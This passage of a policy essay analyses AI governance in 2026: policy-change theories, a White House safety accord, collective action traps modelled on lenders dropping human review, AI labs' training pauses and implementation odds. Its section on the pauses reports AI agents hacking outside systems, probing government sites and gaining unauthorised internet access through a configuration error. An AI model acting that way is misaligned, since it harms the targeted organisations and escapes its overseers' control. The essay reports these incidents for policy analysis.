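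Trump's behaviour is harder to fit to Sabatier's theory. Fifteen days after the hoax post, he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord. Nobody reading Sabatier on 14 September would have forecast the signing, although one could say that Trump's core beliefs stayed the same and that a voluntary deal barely compromised them. The White House may also have had something prepared, since the contents list of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* mentions an AI framework that the White House had decided by mid-August not to publish. It is unclear whether the accord drew on that framework.

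The accord looks more like what Baumgartner and Jones describe, because the issue advanced in a different venue. Congress was leaving Washington, so the executive dealt with the companies directly, through a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), each company has until the end of the year to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

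A new venue can be weaker than the old one. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted, and has no penalties for missed deadlines. The White House is also handling more of AI policy itself. It recently asked staff at the federal AI safety centre, nominally an independent part of the Commerce Department, to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

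Congress had passed none of the main bills by 4 December, but the proposals had become more serious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model; and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside the companies. The SAFE draft is the only one with a Republican backer, and most of it would not take effect until 18 months after passage.

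The politics stream had also changed. The Center for AI Safety headlined its November newsletter with the claim that the elections favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, and Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take over Congress in January 2027. Before the elections, Lieu had privately proposed a special House committee on AI if his party won. Some members disliked the idea because it might take work away from their own committees, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect of those who hold an old venue. A researcher with a finding on frontier AI should probably prepare a short draft for the committee's staff before the committee exists, and a test that the newly hired auditors could use even sooner.

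None of this shows that Coxon's post caused the accord or the bills. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the hacks by AI agents in their letter to their leaders, and the elections would have taken place anyway. The post may mainly have made what others were already preparing happen sooner.

### Whether crises crowd out slow harms

Advising researchers to wait for a crisis may worsen the problem they study. Sahoo argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (March 2026) that governments' habit of chasing visible crises will be the main way people lose control once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people do.

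Sahoo argues that three processes reinforce one another. AI systems that select the news favour vivid, urgent stories, so institutions move money and staff to the most visible problems, even when their own analysts know that a slower problem matters more. Each crisis then uses up emergency funds and experts. An economist who forecasts long-term risks, for example, gets tired of constant interruptions and leaves. Once an institution's capacity falls below a threshold, rebuilding it costs more than the institution will spend while new crises keep coming. As more decisions pass to AI systems whose goals reflect the values held when those goals were set, few people are left with the knowledge or standing to object.

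In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes. Procedures for challenging AI decisions, along with guaranteed minimum attention for important problems, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures reflect the model's assumptions more than they predict the future, because nobody has data on how institutions behave after AGI. Sahoo also overstates the role of crisis-chasing by treating it as the primary mechanism, since the competition between lenders in the human review case would continue even in a year without a crisis.

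The events of September 2026 support part of the argument. Congress focused on extinction and hacking, and the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare are about frontier models rather than who checks a loan decision. The committee's senior Democrat, who doubted Coxon, liked the idea of a special committee because it would be "a waste" to have staff learn so much about AI themselves. This is a small example of the shortage of expertise that worries Sahoo.

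But the alarm also helped produce a proposed remedy for a structural problem. The SAFE draft would let officials limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI development. These limits would apply equally to competing domestic companies. The proposal suggests that attention to crises doesn't always come at the expense of slower problems.

Sahoo proposes budgets for prevention that only a supermajority could change, a requirement that people deliberate on the most important decisions rather than leave them to AI, and separate forums for debating values. Sahoo also proposes barriers between economic, political and cultural power, such as capital controls and limits on corporate political speech. But by Sahoo's own account, institutions that respond rationally to their incentives won't adopt such measures. Somebody would have to adopt them during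 an unusually wide policy window, probably because of a crisis.

On a smaller scale, a team can use a window to get something that lasts after attention fades. The US Federal Reserve, for example, pays its costs from its own income, so it doesn't need Congress to approve its budget each year. If a scandal made legislators ask what to do about automated lending, the team could propose a yearly official statistic on human review and several years' funding for the inspectors. Both would outlast the scandal better than a parliamentary inquiry.

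### Explaining the past and predicting the future

The main criticism of all three theories is that they explain past changes better than they predict new ones. If Congress had passed a law in September 2026, a follower of Kingdon would have said that the three streams had met. It didn't, so the same person can say that the politics stream was missing. Sabatier's followers can call a surprising change, such as Trump's accord, secondary, and almost any institution that acts can count as a new venue. No one could have used these theories in August to predict that Coxon's resignation would draw more than a hundred times as many views as Sharma's.

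Kingdon accepted that chance plays a large part, but argued that it has limits, since an idea without a workable proposal or political support will rarely get far whatever happens. Jones and Baumgartner say that their theory can't predict the date or direction of a particular change. This means it can't help a team decide when to finish a draft. It does predict the pattern of many changes taken together, and researchers have since found the same tall peak and fat tails in budget changes in several other countries.

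Policymakers can predict some useful dates without a theory. On 11 September, anyone who looked at the House calendar could have seen that a law was very unlikely to pass before the elections, and Solender more or less said so. The new Congress in January 2027 and the EU's human oversight rules in December 2027 are also scheduled. The theories add advice on preparing for opportunities that aren't scheduled, and following it wastes little effort if no window opens. Keeping a two-page draft current, for example, might take a few days a year.

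A team can also test whether the theories help it. At the start of each year, it could forecast which venues will take up human review, which proposal they will use, and who will block it, with a probability for each. It should also make a baseline forecast using only the calendar and last year's events, then compare both forecasts with what happened. After four or five years, it would have some idea whether reading Kingdon had improved its judgement.

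## Checking whether one actor can act alone

The compliance director of a large lender could agree with everything in the human review team's paper and still leave the AI's decisions unchecked, because rival lenders would carry on without reviewers. So before the team asks a single firm or state to act, it should work out what would happen to that actor if it acted alone.

The lender may be in a collective action trap, where each actor gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all of them make it. Better evidence won't free the actors, because they may already understand the trap. But some situations that look like traps need only a little trust to resolve, and in others the firms are happy with things as they are.

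### A game with ten firms

Suppose ten lenders all have people check their AI's decisions. In this invented example, a lender that drops the checks saves €4 million a year. Each lender that drops them also makes applicants trust the whole industry a little less, which costs each of the ten lenders, including the one that dropped the checks, €1 million a year.

| Lenders that keep review | Result for each that keeps it | Result for each that drops it |
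|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | – |
| 9 | −1 | 3 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 |
| 1 | −9 | −5 |
| 0 | – | −6 |

A lender gains 3 by dropping review, whatever the others do, because it keeps the whole saving of 4 and bears only 1 of the 10 that its decision costs the industry. All ten lenders can work this out, so they all drop review and end up at −6, when they could have stayed at 0. A lender that keeps review while the other nine drop it ends up at −9, so it would do better to drop it too and end up at −6.

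Five lenders that all stay in a group get −5 each, which is better than the −6 each gets without one. Four lenders would gain nothing from a group, because each would still get −6. But a member that leaves the group of five goes from −5 to −2, so each of them is 3 better off leaving. A charge of more than 3 on any lender that drops review would remove that incentive. The lenders would then not need to trust each other, and none of them would pay the charge if it worked.

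The trap exists because the saving of 4 is larger than a lender's own share of the harm, which is 1, but smaller than the harm to the whole group, which is 10. A government could therefore try to shrink the saving as well as add a charge. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers pay social security contributions and follow minimum wage rules for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI. Exempting reviewers' wages from payroll tax would reduce the saving, but this would be enough on its own only if the saving fell below 1.

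The game also leaves out bankruptcy. Lenders that keep human review always get a payoff 4 lower than those that don't, and over several years they may lose their investors. Human review could disappear this way even if no manager changed their mind about it.

### When trust is enough

Now suppose applicants have come to expect human review. If at least six of the other nine lenders offer it, a lender without it loses a further 6 in business, so dropping review leaves a lender 3 worse off. If fewer than six of the others offer it, applicants stop expecting it, and a lender that drops it gains 3, as before.

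Economists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone keeps review and one in which everyone drops it, and all ten lenders prefer the first. In Rousseau's traditional illustration, a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will leave to chase a hare.

A lender in this position only needs to be confident that six others will keep their reviewers. Published staffing figures or a joint announcement might be enough. No punishment is needed, because no lender gains by breaking the promise. In the original game, lenders would make the same promise and then break it.

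The assurance game depends on applicants being able to tell which lenders have reviewers. Often they can't, and then a lender loses no business by secretly dropping review, so the lenders are back in the trap. A trustworthy certificate might therefore help more than you would expect from its modest cost.

### Signs that tell them apart

The most informative evidence is what a firm does when it is confident its rivals are showing restraint. If the first lender dismissed its reviewers when it knew the other nine still had theirs, it was probably in a trap or simply wanted the money. If lenders cut reviewers only after rumours that others had, and rehired them when the rumours proved false, they were more likely in an assurance game.

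What firms ask for is also a clue. A firm in an assurance game wants to know what its rivals are doing, while a firm in a trap should want inspectors and penalties, including for itself. Earlier promises help too, since a pledge without penalties can last in an assurance game but tends to decay in a trap. The nonbinding accord between six AI companies and the White House may become a test of this, but only when an auditor asks one of them to delay something, since companies of this size can easily afford to hire an auditor.

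A third possibility may fit human review best. Suppose each lender loses only 0.3 from the lost trust for every lender that drops review. When all ten drop it, each ends up 1 better off than before. The harm falls on applicants, so the lenders have no reason to agree among themselves to keep review.

Lenders that oppose a rule even though it would also bind their rivals are probably in this position. But they might instead dislike the rule's details or doubt that it would be enforced on everyone. Interviews won't settle which explanation is right, because managers find it convenient to blame competitors.

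### Models of over-automation

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models the trap formally. Firms can replace workers with AI, but laid-off workers spend less, which reduces sales for every firm. In the simplest case, with no adjustment costs, each task a firm automates saves it *s* and costs all *N* firms together *ℓ* in lost sales. The firm bears only its share, *ℓ/N*, so it automates if *s* is larger than *ℓ/N*.

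For example, suppose automating a task saves a firm €40 and costs the industry €100 in sales. A monopolist would lose €60 by automating. With two firms, each bears €50 of the loss, so neither automates. With three, each bears about €33, so a firm gains about €7 by automating. Once all three have automated, each is €60 worse off per task than if none had. Above a critical number of firms, full automation is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, but it harms them all whenever *s* is less than *ℓ*.

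The paper also explains why talking wouldn't help. Even if every firm acknowledged that restraint would raise everyone's profits, each would still do best by automating. The problem therefore differs from a pure coordination failure, in which firms only need to agree on which outcome to aim for.

The result complicates competition policy, because breaking up a dominant firm could push an industry over the threshold. But it rests on strong assumptions. If laid-off workers soon find other jobs, *ℓ* is small and may be less than *s*, in which case automation raises profits and the firms aren't trapped. The model also applies only partly to human review. A few hundred dismissed reviewers are a tiny share of a lender's customers, so the shared cost would have to come from something else, such as lost trust, and nobody has measured that.

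*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In its model, displaced workers take time to find new work and can't borrow enough to support themselves in the meantime. Firms ignore this and automate too fast, so a government can improve matters by slowing them down. But because the harm falls mainly on workers, these firms would probably lobby against a tax on their own automation, whereas firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* would have reason to vote for one.

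More information can make a trap worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can skimp on safety to build a powerful AI first. In the model, the danger can rise as teams learn more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risk. Publishing every team's position, a sensible remedy in an assurance game, could backfire in such a race.

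### Remedies that change the game

Here are the main remedies for the ten lenders, with the people who could supply them.

| Remedy | Who could supply it | What changes for a lender | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | A legislature, with a supervisor to enforce it | Dropping review brings a fine | Lenders pass off token checks as review, or the legislature postpones the rule, as the EU did |
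| Tax on unreviewed decisions | A finance ministry | Dropping review costs more than it saves | Nobody can count the decisions reliably, or lenders lobby the rate down |
| Liability | Courts, or a legislature that makes it easier to sue | Wrongly rejected applicants win damages | Applicants don't know that nobody read their file |
| Agreement that starts once enough have joined | A trade association, or a treaty conference for states | Nobody has to go first | Members leave later, or competition law forbids the deal |
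| Monitoring among peers | The lenders | Rivals notice cheating and respond | Lenders can't see into each other's offices |

The size of the charge matters a great deal. A fine works only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than 3. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed 30. A tax of 2 would raise some money and bring back no reviewers, because each lender would still gain 1 by doing without them. (Real lenders differ, so a low tax would probably change the minds of a few.)

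Liability looks even weaker after a rough calculation. Say a lender without reviewers wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year, and ten of them sue and win. To cost the lender €3 million, their awards would have to average €300,000, far more than a court is likely to give for a refused loan. A legislature could allow group claims, or make the lender prove that a person looked at the file.

A country's rules and taxes also have limited reach abroad. The game shows why Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to work poorly unless most competitors adopt them. If one country binds five of the ten lenders, those five can no longer leave the group, but they are still 4 behind the five foreign lenders. A stricter, more expensive limit increases the reward for lending from another country. Whether one country can still act alone depends on the market. It can require a licence from anyone who lends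 to its residents, wherever the lender is based, but it has much less control over a company that trains an AI model abroad.

An agreement that takes effect only once enough members have joined removes the fear of being the one who ends up at −9. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with states that stayed out, which put those states at a disadvantage.

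A starting threshold doesn't stop members from leaving afterwards. Suppose all ten lenders have signed, and the rest will quit if one leaves. The one that leaves gains 3 in the first year but is 6 worse off every year after that, so a lender with any patience will stay. In a group of five, it gains 3 at first but is then only 1 worse off each year, so the gain takes three more years to cancel out. Small groups are therefore more fragile. The threat of others quitting is also less likely to deter a firm that expects the first year to decide everything, which is roughly what some people believe about the race to build superintelligence.

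Agreements between firms also face a legal problem, because competition law is meant to stop rivals from jointly holding back. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. In a September 2026 statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", but this call doesn't protect the companies from a federal antitrust case. Lenders that agreed to keep paying for reviewers could face the same problem, so a competition authority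 may need to approve the agreement, or the supervisor could make it a rule.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom describes many groups that managed shared resources without much help from the state. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, had fought over the best spots, so they listed the spots, drew lots for them each September, and moved along by one each day so that everybody got a turn. A fisher who took somebody else's spot would find its rightful user there, so enforcement took almost no effort. Groups that lasted usually had clear membership, a say in their own rules, monitors who answered to the members, and penalties that started small.

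Lenders could copy some of this, for instance by sending one another test applications with planted errors. But the fishers depended on the fishery themselves and could see each other's boats. Lenders can't easily see whether a rival's reviewer read the file, and the people who suffer from bad review aren't members of the group, so applicants, or a consumer body acting for them, would need to take part in the monitoring.

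### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, OpenAI twice announced that it had paused training its most advanced models. It made both decisions itself, so they test how far one company can act without its rivals.

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, added that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold and that the security work had caused great cost and delay. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A less careful rival can avoid this continuing expense.

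*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a second pause in late September and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. That month, one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training had resumed by 24 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026).

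If the companies are in a trap, we would expect a pause by one of them to be brief and its rivals to carry on. OpenAI's pauses were brief, and it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the first pause (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

Anthropic's behaviour fits less well. In mid-August it maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that two weeks later the company disclosed that it had paused some training. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents reported in late July. That suggests the pause began before OpenAI announced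 its own on 18 August, so the announcement probably didn't cause it. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already mentioned a pause in July, so Anthropic may have known that its main rival was slowing down.

The simplest explanation is that each company had its own reasons to pause. Their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and another attack could easily have done each company more harm than a few weeks' delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. So the pauses are good evidence that a company can stop alone to deal with a risk to itself, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for a risk it shares with everyone.

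Anthropic's next delay is a better test because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

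Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. For a law that would bind everyone, Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Although Anthropic openly wants a limit, it accepted less than a quarter of that delay when acting alone, which is a rough indication of how much competition matters. The difference may have other causes, since Anthropic describes its own wait as an experiment. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, so the wait doesn't seem to have alarmed investors much.

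In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, according to The Decoder's summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June, Anthropic had said that the world should have the option of a pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, and not "private companies acting alone", must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

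The companies' lobbying casts some doubt on the claim that competition traps them. A trapped company should welcome a rule that also binds its rivals, yet Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI may have had good objections to those particular bills. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Slowing every company also tends to protect the one in front, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

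In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) sorts his proposals by who would have to act together. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did. Common limits on the pace of progress would require other companies in democratic countries to join and governments to help with the legal obstacles. The last step requires agreement with authoritarian states. Admitting evaluators would probably lose Anthropic less ground to its rivals than a long delay would, and the benefit may outweigh that loss, because a limit that nobody can check won't last long.

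Even a strict American law would deal only with the trap between American companies. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping that month to share information on the dangers of AI, which could help a lot if both governments would rather slow down together than race. But Trump also told reporters that the US was far ahead of China and would stay there, which suggests he would rather win the race.

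### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2013, governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Most of these talks have taken place in Geneva under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

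A military power would hesitate to give up autonomous weapons on its own, because a drone that has to wait for a person's approval may lose to one that doesn't. A drone that needs approval may also stop working when the enemy jams its radio link. The state is in the same position as the lender at −9, except that it may lose a war.

But states differ much more than the ten lenders do. A country that has no prospect of building these weapons gives up little by banning them and gains some protection. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. There were always enough willing states, but the Geneva convention works by consensus, so any one of the few that would have to give something up can block a decision.

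The willing states could go ahead without the others, as Canada and its allies did when they left the same forum and concluded a treaty banning landmines in Ottawa in 1997. More than 160 states joined, but the US, Russia and China did not. The treaty made mines much less acceptable, and its members destroyed tens of millions of them. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw because they feared Russia, which had not accepted the same limits. Their position was much like that of members of the group of five lenders.

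Autonomous weapons would be harder to police than mines. Whether a drone waits for a person's approval can depend on its software, which the owner can change after an inspection. So even a binding treaty might not impose anything like the charge above 3. The November agreement has given the talks a task and a deadline, but no state yet loses anything by carrying on as before. Diplomats already have plenty of statements of principle, so researchers may be more useful in the next two years if they work on ways to prove that a person approved an attack, such as records that nobody can alter later.

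### When one actor moves the others

Sometimes a single actor can change the payoffs that make a trap look hopeless. In 1959 Volvo began fitting the three-point seat belt and let other carmakers use its patent, so they could no longer claim that a good belt was impractical. It still took laws to get belts into most cars and to get people to wear them. A lender might similarly find a way to review cases properly for 0.9 instead of 4. Dropping review would then cost a lender more than it saved, and rivals could copy the method out of self-interest.

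Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a broader claim for what he calls the Race to the Top. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

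The mechanism is plausible, since skilled AI researchers are scarce and a practice that attracts them can be worth adopting for that reason alone. But the evidence is Amodei's account of his own company. He also concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The mechanism should work better for practices that recruits can see and that demand little of the company, such as publishing a safety report, than for a year's delay. Amodei evidently doesn't think it is sufficient, because he calls for legislation in the same essay.

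His embedded evaluators are the most promising recent example. Anthropic committed to them in September, and by the end of the month the White House accord recommended similar steps to the other companies. Anthropic may have set a standard simply by having a workable version ready. But the hacks and the alarm in Washington also added pressure for such steps, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed.

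A government that controls a large market has more leverage. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains that companies often follow EU rules worldwide because they can't afford to leave the European market and because making one product is cheaper than making two. The second reason applies poorly to human review, since a bank can easily keep reviewers only for its European applicants. Hiring software is more promising. A supplier that must let a person reopen rejected applications may well sell the same version everywhere, although customers outside Europe would still have to pay someone to use that feature.

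One cooperative lender could therefore still help the human review team, even though its example won't persuade its rivals to give up 4 million euros a year. If it brings back its reviewers and publishes what they cost and how many mistakes they caught, the supervisor will have real figures to weigh against the industry's claim that review is unaffordable.

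## Estimating whether a long chain will hold

Suppose one lender brings back its reviewers, and the financial supervisor finds its figures convincing. Most of the human review chain still has to happen, from the legislature's vote to a reviewer being willing to overrule the AI. Even if every step looks likely, the whole chain can be more likely to fail than to work. Political scientists have argued about how to estimate the odds of such a chain since 1973, when Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky published *Implementation*, a study of a jobs programme in Oakland, California.

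### The Oakland programme

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a new federal agency, set aside about $23 million for Oakland and promised some 3,000 jobs. It wanted the jobs to go to the long-term unemployed, most of whom belonged to racial minorities. In a central project, the Port of Oakland, a local public body, would use federal money to build an aircraft maintenance hangar and lease it to World Airways, which would hire local people.

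O'Toole (2011) notes in *The EDA in Oakland* that the project had funding, apparent local support and little open conflict. But World Airways rejected any contract that would let the agency reclaim funds if hiring fell short, and agreed only to supply a hiring plan. In 1968 the port asked for nearly $5 million more for the hangar, and the agency took until early 1969 to refuse. The training scheme needed approval from the company, the agency, the state employment department and two other federal departments. After almost two years of talks, one of those departments vetoed it. The port didn't commission architects' plans until mid-1971. By then the project had created perhaps 100 jobs, few of them for the long-term unemployed.

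Pressman and Wildavsky thought the causes were "of a prosaic and everyday character". They counted 30 decision points and 70 clearances. A clearance is the consent of one actor at one decision point, which a measure needs before it can proceed. They then calculated the probability of getting all 70 clearances, for several different probabilities of getting each one. The table repeats their calculation and adds a chain of seven links for comparison.

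| Chance at each step | All 7 steps succeed | All 70 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | About 1 in 6 million |
| 90% | 48% | About 1 in 1,600 |
| 95% | 70% | 3% |
| 99% | 93% | 49% |

Even if each participant has a 99 percent chance of agreeing, the programme has slightly less than an even chance of succeeding. The book's subtitle accordingly includes the phrase "it's amazing that federal programs work at all".

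Oakland's mayor, John Reading, disputed that the programme had failed. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, reports that Reading wrote to the *New York Times* after it praised the book. Reading said that a marine terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 percent of them for minorities. The figure came from the port, which had received much of the money, and Miernyk found it hard to check because the employment statistics covered five counties. By the end of 1972 the EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects in the city. If the mayor was even half right, much of the programme was delayed rather than stopped, and a model in which one refusal ends everything would describe it poorly.

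### The seven links

This example uses an invented 90 percent chance that each link in the human review chain holds. If the links are independent, so that one link holding doesn't change the odds for the others, the chance that all seven hold is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 0.48.

Independence is a strong assumption, but the team can estimate a range without it. Suppose each of the seven links breaks in ten of 100 equally likely futures. If the links all break in the same ten futures, perhaps because a hostile government comes to power, the chain holds in the other 90. If no two links ever break in the same future, the chain fails in 70 futures and holds in only 30. So if the team knows nothing about how the links depend on each other, it can say only that the probability of the chain holding is between 0.3 and 0.9.

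That is a wide range, but considering how the links depend on each other can narrow it. A shared cause of failure usually makes a chain more likely to hold, because the failures tend to happen together, leaving more cases where every link succeeds. For example, a government that cares about human review will probably pass the law, fund the inspectors and press for the standard. A chain is less likely to hold when success at one link makes the next harder. Legislators may vote for a duty because they expect nobody to enforce it, and some of them would have voted no if the law had come with a large inspection budget. In Oakland, the agency's efforts to secure the hiring promises delayed the construction that was supposed to create the jobs.

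### Bowen and Alexander

Elinor Bowen replied to Pressman and Wildavsky in 1982, using the same probability theory to reach a more optimistic conclusion. People who want a programme to succeed usually try again after a refusal. If each attempt at a link has a 90 percent chance of success and the team can retry once, the link fails one time in a hundred, and a chain of seven such links has a 93 percent chance of holding. In Oakland, a single retry at each of the 70 clearances would raise the chance of success from 1 in 1,600 to about 49 percent, and a second retry would raise it to 93 percent.

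Bowen called this persistence and recommended other tactics. Packaging means asking for several clearances at once. If the legislature adopts the duty, names the inspectors and sets the standard in one law, advocates need to win one vote instead of three. A bandwagon forms when early agreement makes later agreement more likely. If the first of seven links has a 90 percent chance of holding, and each success raises the next link's chance to 97 percent, the whole chain has about a 75 percent chance. Advocates can also drop part of a policy so that they no longer need the consents it requires.

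Retrying probably helps less in practice than on paper. A department that vetoes a training scheme usually has a reason, which will still apply the following month. If a second attempt works only half the time, each link holds 95 percent of the time and the chain 70 percent. Retries also take time. In the example with seven links, there is a 52 percent chance that at least one will need a second attempt, and a team with a 2027 deadline may not have a year to spare for it.

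Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, objected more fundamentally that the calculation's percentages had no empirical basis, so the supposed proof depended on figures that Pressman and Wildavsky had assumed. Alexander also concluded that the model fits only one special case of how implementation works, and that success may require organisations to depend on each other. O'Toole similarly complains that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted the theory to the story afterwards.

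The 0.9s in the human review case have no better basis, but they are still useful for comparing links. Suppose the legislature's vote has a 40 percent chance and the other six links stay at 90 percent. The chain then has a 21 percent chance of holding. Raising the vote to 60 percent would increase that to 32 percent, while raising one of the other links to 99 percent would increase it only to 23 percent. The team doesn't need accurate figures to see that it should work on the vote, provided it can influence the vote at all. A low total is no reason by itself to stop, because even a 21 percent chance could be well worth two years of three people's work if the harm is large.

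### How to make anything look unlikely

The same calculation can mislead people who do it carefully. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 percent chance, which multiplies to less than 2 percent. According to *The multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages when prediction markets put his chances at 74 percent, while Silver's figures for the remaining two implied 25 percent.

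The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate a general error. The correct rule, for three steps, is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The second and third terms are conditional. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than anyone thought, so the chance of surviving the fifth should go up. People often forget this and use the chance they would have given each stage at the start. They also avoid figures such as 97 percent because these sound overconfident. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, quotes Yudkowsky's warning that with enough stages you can "drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero". Someone who lists ten stages and gives none of them more than 80 percent will end up with an overall probability below 11 percent.

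Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agrees that people can misuse the method but defends it as generally good. That seems right, since the rule is a law of probability and the errors come from the figures people put into it.

For the human review team, this means asking how likely each link is to hold if the earlier ones have held. For example, the team would ask how likely a good standard is, given that a legislature has just voted for a duty of review and firms need to know what it means. *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis* (Bardach and Patashnik, 2016) recommends imagining that a policy has failed and writing an account, as if from the future, of how that happened. If the account is very easy to write, it probably identifies a weak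 link.

The team can also set the individual links aside and look at how often similar laws have taken effect on time and done what they were supposed to. If that rate is very different from the probability they got by multiplying the links, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. Two recent laws on AI in hiring and lending are obvious cases to check.

### The EU's late standards

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and gave firms and governments two years to prepare for its main rules on high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit. In that time, European standards bodies had to write technical standards, and each country had to name authorities to enforce the rules. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports delays in both. Firms therefore risked having to prove that they met requirements before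 those requirements were fully specified.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the rules. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). It moved the deadline for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI used as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

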